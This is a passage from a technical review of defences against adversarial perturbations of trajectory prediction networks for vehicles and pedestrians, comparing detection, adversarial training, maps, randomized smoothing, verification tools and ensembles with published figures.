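Smoothing without retraining makes forecasts for normal paths less accurate because the networks were not trained on smoothed paths. To limit this, Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues built a detector that flags a path if its acceleration varies too much. It caught 88 per cent of adversarial paths but also flagged 27 per cent of normal ones. If one path in a thousand were adversarial, there would be about 300 false alarms for every correct one. That may be tolerable if an alarm only triggers smoothing, but not if it makes the car brake.

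The detector worked about equally well on perturbations made for each of the three models. It examines the path, not the predictor's response, so it should catch a transferred perturbation as often as a direct one. The researchers did not test this, since their transfer experiment used only undefended models. They also describe an altered path smooth enough to hide a real lane change even after the retraining.

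### Training on perturbed histories

Adversarial training adds perturbed histories to the training data so the network learns to forecast correctly from them. Saadatnejad and colleagues fine-tuned D-Pool on a mixture of original and adversarial histories, with each shift limited to 0.03 m. The collision rate under attack fell from 37.3 to 14.7 per cent. Fine-tuning on random noise lowered it only to 36.1 per cent.

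Fine-tuning made predictions slightly less accurate, raising ADE from 0.57 to 0.60 m and FDE from 1.23 to 1.28 m. Collisions on unaltered histories fell from 7.3 to 6.5 per cent, but the attack still more than doubled that rate. The researchers give no collision rates for the fine-tuned network at larger perturbation limits. Repeating their noise test on the fine-tuned network would show whether it had learned to rely less on the last position or to keep people apart.

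Random perturbations helped the vehicle predictor Trajectron++ more, cutting its error under attack by 24 per cent. Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues suggest that the perturbations reduced overfitting, because Trajectron++ is a complicated network for such simple data.

*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adapts adversarial training to predictors that produce several random forecasts. The randomness makes the gradient unreliable, so a standard attack generates weak training examples. The method, RobustTraj, replaces the random draw with its most likely value while searching for a perturbation. It also keeps training on unaltered paths, penalizes large changes in the network's internal summary of the history, and adds realistic extra paths generated by a model of vehicle motion.

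The table shows ADE in metres on nuScenes, scored on the best of five forecasts, for white-box attacks that could move each position by up to 1 m:

| Training | AgentFormer, unaltered | AgentFormer, attacked | Social-GAN, unaltered | Social-GAN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 | 8.57 | 4.80 | 20.15 |
| Data augmentation and smoothing | 2.13 | 6.62 | 5.61 | 16.14 |
| Standard adversarial training | 2.56 | 6.81 | 6.55 | 14.63 |
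| RobustTraj | 1.95 | 2.86 | 5.07 | 6.94 |

In a separate test with a planner, attacks caused ten collisions when the planner used the ordinary AgentFormer and none when it used the RobustTraj version.

These are the largest gains from any training method here, but the attacks used for the table limited only how far each position could move. With positions half a second apart, many of the altered paths probably zigzagged in ways no car could. A network can learn to discount such paths and still be misled by a gentle false turn. AdvDO, which generates driveable paths, would be a better test. So would perturbations computed on ordinary models, which Cao and colleagues do not include in their main results.

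Adversarial training may help against transfer. In the linear approximation described earlier, the damage a transferred perturbation does is proportional to the size of the target's gradient, so training that shrinks the gradient protects the target whichever model the perturbation was made on. But among image classifiers, perturbations transferred more readily between networks that had been trained to resist attacks, and the same might happen with trajectory predictors. If every manufacturer trained its predictors this way, each might be harder to attack, but the remaining weaknesses might be more widely shared.

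### Adding a map

An attacker who alters a car's path cannot alter the road layout, so a predictor that also uses a map should be harder to mislead. Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues compared Trajectron++ with and without a map on nuScenes. They reported that the map lowered ADE by 22 per cent on normal paths and 31 per cent under attack.

The errors in their own table don't match this description:

| Version of Trajectron++ | ADE, normal (m) | ADE, attacked (m) | FDE, attacked (m) |
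|---|---|---|---|
| Without map | 5.31 | 8.73 | 17.1 |
| With map | 2.69 | 6.81 | 11.8 |

According to these figures, the map lowered ADE by 49 per cent on normal paths. Under attack, it lowered ADE by 22 per cent and FDE by 31 per cent. The map made the forecasts more accurate but no less sensitive to the perturbation, since the attack added 4.12 m to ADE with the map and 3.42 m without it.

Maps are also the only kind of added information whose effect on transfer researchers have tested. In the AdvDO experiments, perturbations transferred well between versions of the same network with and without a map, so an attacker whose surrogate doesn't use a map can still do much of the damage to a target that does.

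### Randomized smoothing

All the defences so far could fail against an attack that nobody has tried. Randomized smoothing offers a guarantee instead. For a predictor with one output path, the version based on medians works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the observed history and add independent random noise, with standard deviation σ, to every coordinate.
2. Run the predictor on each copy.
3. For each predicted coordinate, take the median of all the forecasts.

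Suppose an attacker alters the history by a total of R, where R is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. This moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by R. If R is small compared with σ, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the median cannot move far. In the notation of Bahari and colleagues, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original forecasts:

Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ)

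where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If R is 0.1 m and σ is 0.2 m, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles.

The guarantee holds for every perturbation with a total size of R or less, whether it was computed on Social-LSTM, computed on the target itself or caused by an error in the tracking software. A valid guarantee therefore makes a transfer test unnecessary for perturbations of that size.

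Bahari and colleagues applied the method to three pedestrian predictors, with R set to 0.1 m and a Wiener filter to clean each noisy copy. In the table, "worst case" means the worst outcome the guarantee cannot rule out, so an actual attack might do less damage.

| Smoothed model | FDE (m) | Worst-case FDE (m) | Collisions (%) | Worst-case collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.23 | 2.00 | 9.0 | 49 |
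| AutoBot | 1.17 | 2.05 | 9.3 | 53 |
| EqMotion | 1.14 | 2.07 | 10.6 | 57 |

The method reduces accuracy only slightly, and processing 100 noisy copies took less than 0.1 seconds on one graphics card. It gives weak protection against false collisions, because in about half the cases a neighbour's actual path passes through the region where the forecast might fall. The guarantee strictly requires exact percentiles, but the published algorithm estimates them from 100 forecasts and does not account for sampling error, which is about five percentage points at the 69th percentile.

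Randomized smoothing also does not remove a steady dependence on the last step, although it does reduce abrupt responses to small changes. If the predictor is the constant-velocity model, the noise cancels out and the median forecast is unchanged, so a perturbation totalling 0.1 m can still move the final position by 1.8 m. The Wiener filter is the part of the method that spreads reliance over more positions. For an FDE of 1.2 m, it narrowed EqMotion's bound from 1.20 to 0.78 m on either side of the final forecast.

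### Do the guarantees cover the perturbations that cause failures?

Attack studies usually give the average shift per position, while these guarantees use the total size. For nine positions, the total is at least three times the average, and more if the shifts are uneven, as they are in S-ATTack. The table puts both on the same scale:

| Perturbation or guarantee | Total size (m) |
|---|---|
| S-ATTack on Social-LSTM, average | at least 0.09 |
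| Guarantee for D-Pool, AutoBot and EqMotion | 0.10 |
| S-ATTack on D-Pool, average | at least 0.13 |
| S-ATTack on Social Attention, average | at least 0.17 |
| Illustrated transfer from D-Pool to two other models | at least 0.45 |
| Every position moved by 0.2 m | 0.60 |

A guarantee at 0.1 m thus covers only perturbations smaller than the average one that defeated the undefended D-Pool, and much smaller than the only transferred perturbation whose size is known.

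Zhang and colleagues, in *TrajRS* (June 2026), certify much larger radii by asking a different question. They choose a distance s and call a forecast safe if it stays within s of the true path on average. They then add noise to the history many times and calculate a cautious lower estimate, p, of the probability that the forecasts are safe. If p is above one half, the certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

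For one case from the Hotel recordings, with σ set to 0.3 m, they certified these radii for all the forecasts a model might produce:

| Smoothed model | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MID | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

With this noise level and 1,000 noisy copies, the procedure can certify a radius of at most 0.73 m, so the true radii for Trajectron++ and MID may be larger. A radius of 0.73 m would cover a shift of 0.2 m at all eight observed positions.

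The drawback is a loose definition of safety. For someone walking steadily at 1.3 m/s, a forecast in a direction 34 degrees off counts as safe at s = 2 m. A forecast that the person will stand still counts as safe at 4 m, and a forecast that they will walk off at a right angle counts as safe at 5 m. Any of these errors could put the forecast on top of a neighbour. The calculation also needs the person's true future path, so a developer can use it to compare models on recorded scenes, but a robot cannot use it to check whether its current forecast is reliable.

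### Randomized smoothing under attack

A smoothed predictor may be more robust to attacks than it is guaranteed to be. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested smoothed predictors on vehicle trajectories without calculating any guarantees. The smoothing averaged forecasts from 20 noisy copies of the input, with noise added either to the positions or to the acceleration and steering that produced them. The attack came from *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the altered path driveable.

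The table gives ADE in metres for noise of 0.25 m. L-GAP contains left turns from a driving simulator, and rounD contains German roundabouts.

| Model and dataset | Noise added to | Unaltered | Attack limit 0.25 m | Attack limit 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, rounD | nothing | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | positions | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | controls, in training too | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
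| Trajectron++, L-GAP | nothing | 0.47 | 0.66 | 2.06 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | positions | 0.47 | 0.64 | 2.02 |
| ADAPT, rounD | nothing | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| ADAPT, rounD | controls | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | nothing | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.95 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | controls | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.43 |

The benefit of adding noise ranges from very large to almost nothing, and depends partly on choosing the right noise. Adding 1 m of control noise to Trajectron++ on rounD, without retraining, raised the error at the smaller attack limit from 4.99 to 10.60 m. Trajectron++'s error on unaltered rounD paths roughly tripled, although Schumann and colleagues describe the loss of normal accuracy as marginal at most.

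They do not state whether the attack took the smoothing into account. If it didn't, the results measure how well perturbations transfer from an undefended model to its smoothed version, and an attacker who averaged gradients over noisy copies of the input might do more damage.

### Checking a model without changing it

*TRAJPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) checks existing pedestrian predictors instead of modifying them. It applies thousands of random perturbations to everyone's histories, up to 0.03 m per coordinate, and records the resulting forecast errors. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the error from the perturbation, with a margin wide enough to cover every sampled error. If the formula's highest value plus the margin stays below a chosen threshold, the tool labels the model robust for that case.

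The formula covers the most extreme combinations of shifts, which random sampling almost never reaches, so this is a stronger check than random testing alone. But the guarantee is only that, with 99 per cent confidence, at most 1 per cent of random perturbations fall outside the margin. Attackers look for such exceptions, and a transferred perturbation could be one. Projected gradient descent found no failures in the cases that the tool had declared robust, but the researchers ran it on only two of the four models.

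The tool checked 15 cases from the ETH and UCY recordings against a threshold of 1 m for the best of 20 forecasts. It found perturbations that broke the threshold in 13 cases for AgentFormer but only two for MemoNet. In an illustrated case, all four models tended to be most sensitive to the person's own recent positions. This is further evidence that newer models, including a transformer and a diffusion model, depend on the last few steps.

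### Running several predictors side by side

If predictors failed independently, a robot could run several and ignore a forecast that the others did not support. Transfer undermines this defence. Saadatnejad and colleagues reported collision rates for four recurrent predictors. If a robot ran all four, those rates imply that an average of 0.4 of them would forecast a collision on unaltered histories, rising to between 2.7 and 3.1 after an attack on just one.

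When D-Pool was the source, an average of 3.1 of the four predictors forecast a collision, so at least three must have done so in at least 55 per cent of cases. A majority vote would therefore have failed at least that often, even though the attacker made no effort to fool the other three. Requiring the predictors to agree on which neighbour is involved and when the collision happens would be stricter, but the published rates don't show how much it would help.

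Averaging the forecasts has a similar problem. Suppose N predictors respond equally strongly to perturbations, and the cosine between any two of their gradients is c. The largest shift an attacker can cause in the average forecast, as a fraction of the shift in a single forecast, is

√[ (1 + (N − 1)c) / N ]

Four unrelated predictors have a c of 0 and halve the shift. In the pedestrian tests, transferred perturbations did about three quarters as much damage as direct ones, which corresponds to a c of 0.75 in the linear approximation. At that value, four predictors would reduce the shift by only 10 per cent, and adding more could bring the total reduction to no more than 13 per cent.

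Developers could choose which predictors to pair by measuring how well perturbations transfer between them, rather than by comparing their designs, but they would have to measure transfer in both directions. Social-GAN looks like a good partner for Social-LSTM when the attacker crafts perturbations on Social-LSTM, but not when the attacker crafts them on Social-GAN.

Very different predictors can share almost no weaknesses, like the constant-velocity model and the fitted line in the linear example. A false last step makes their forecasts diverge, which could serve as a warning. But a real turn also makes them diverge, so the planner would still have to choose between the forecasts. Another observation 0.4 seconds later might often distinguish the two cases, because a real turn continues, while a false sideways movement soon reaches the perturbation limit.

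Another option is to combine a neural network with physical rules. The social-force model's resistance to transferred collisions makes this attractive. Saadatnejad and colleagues recommend it, but they tested neither a hybrid nor an ensemble. The type of rule matters, since Trajectron++'s built-in model of how cars move does not protect it from direct attacks. A forecast can obey the laws of motion and still be completely wrong.

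As with the social-force model, a rule that pushes predicted paths apart could keep the collision rate low even if the forecasts were badly wrong. A fair test of a hybrid would therefore measure displacement error as well as collisions. It would also use both perturbations computed on the hybrid itself and ones transferred from ordinary networks.
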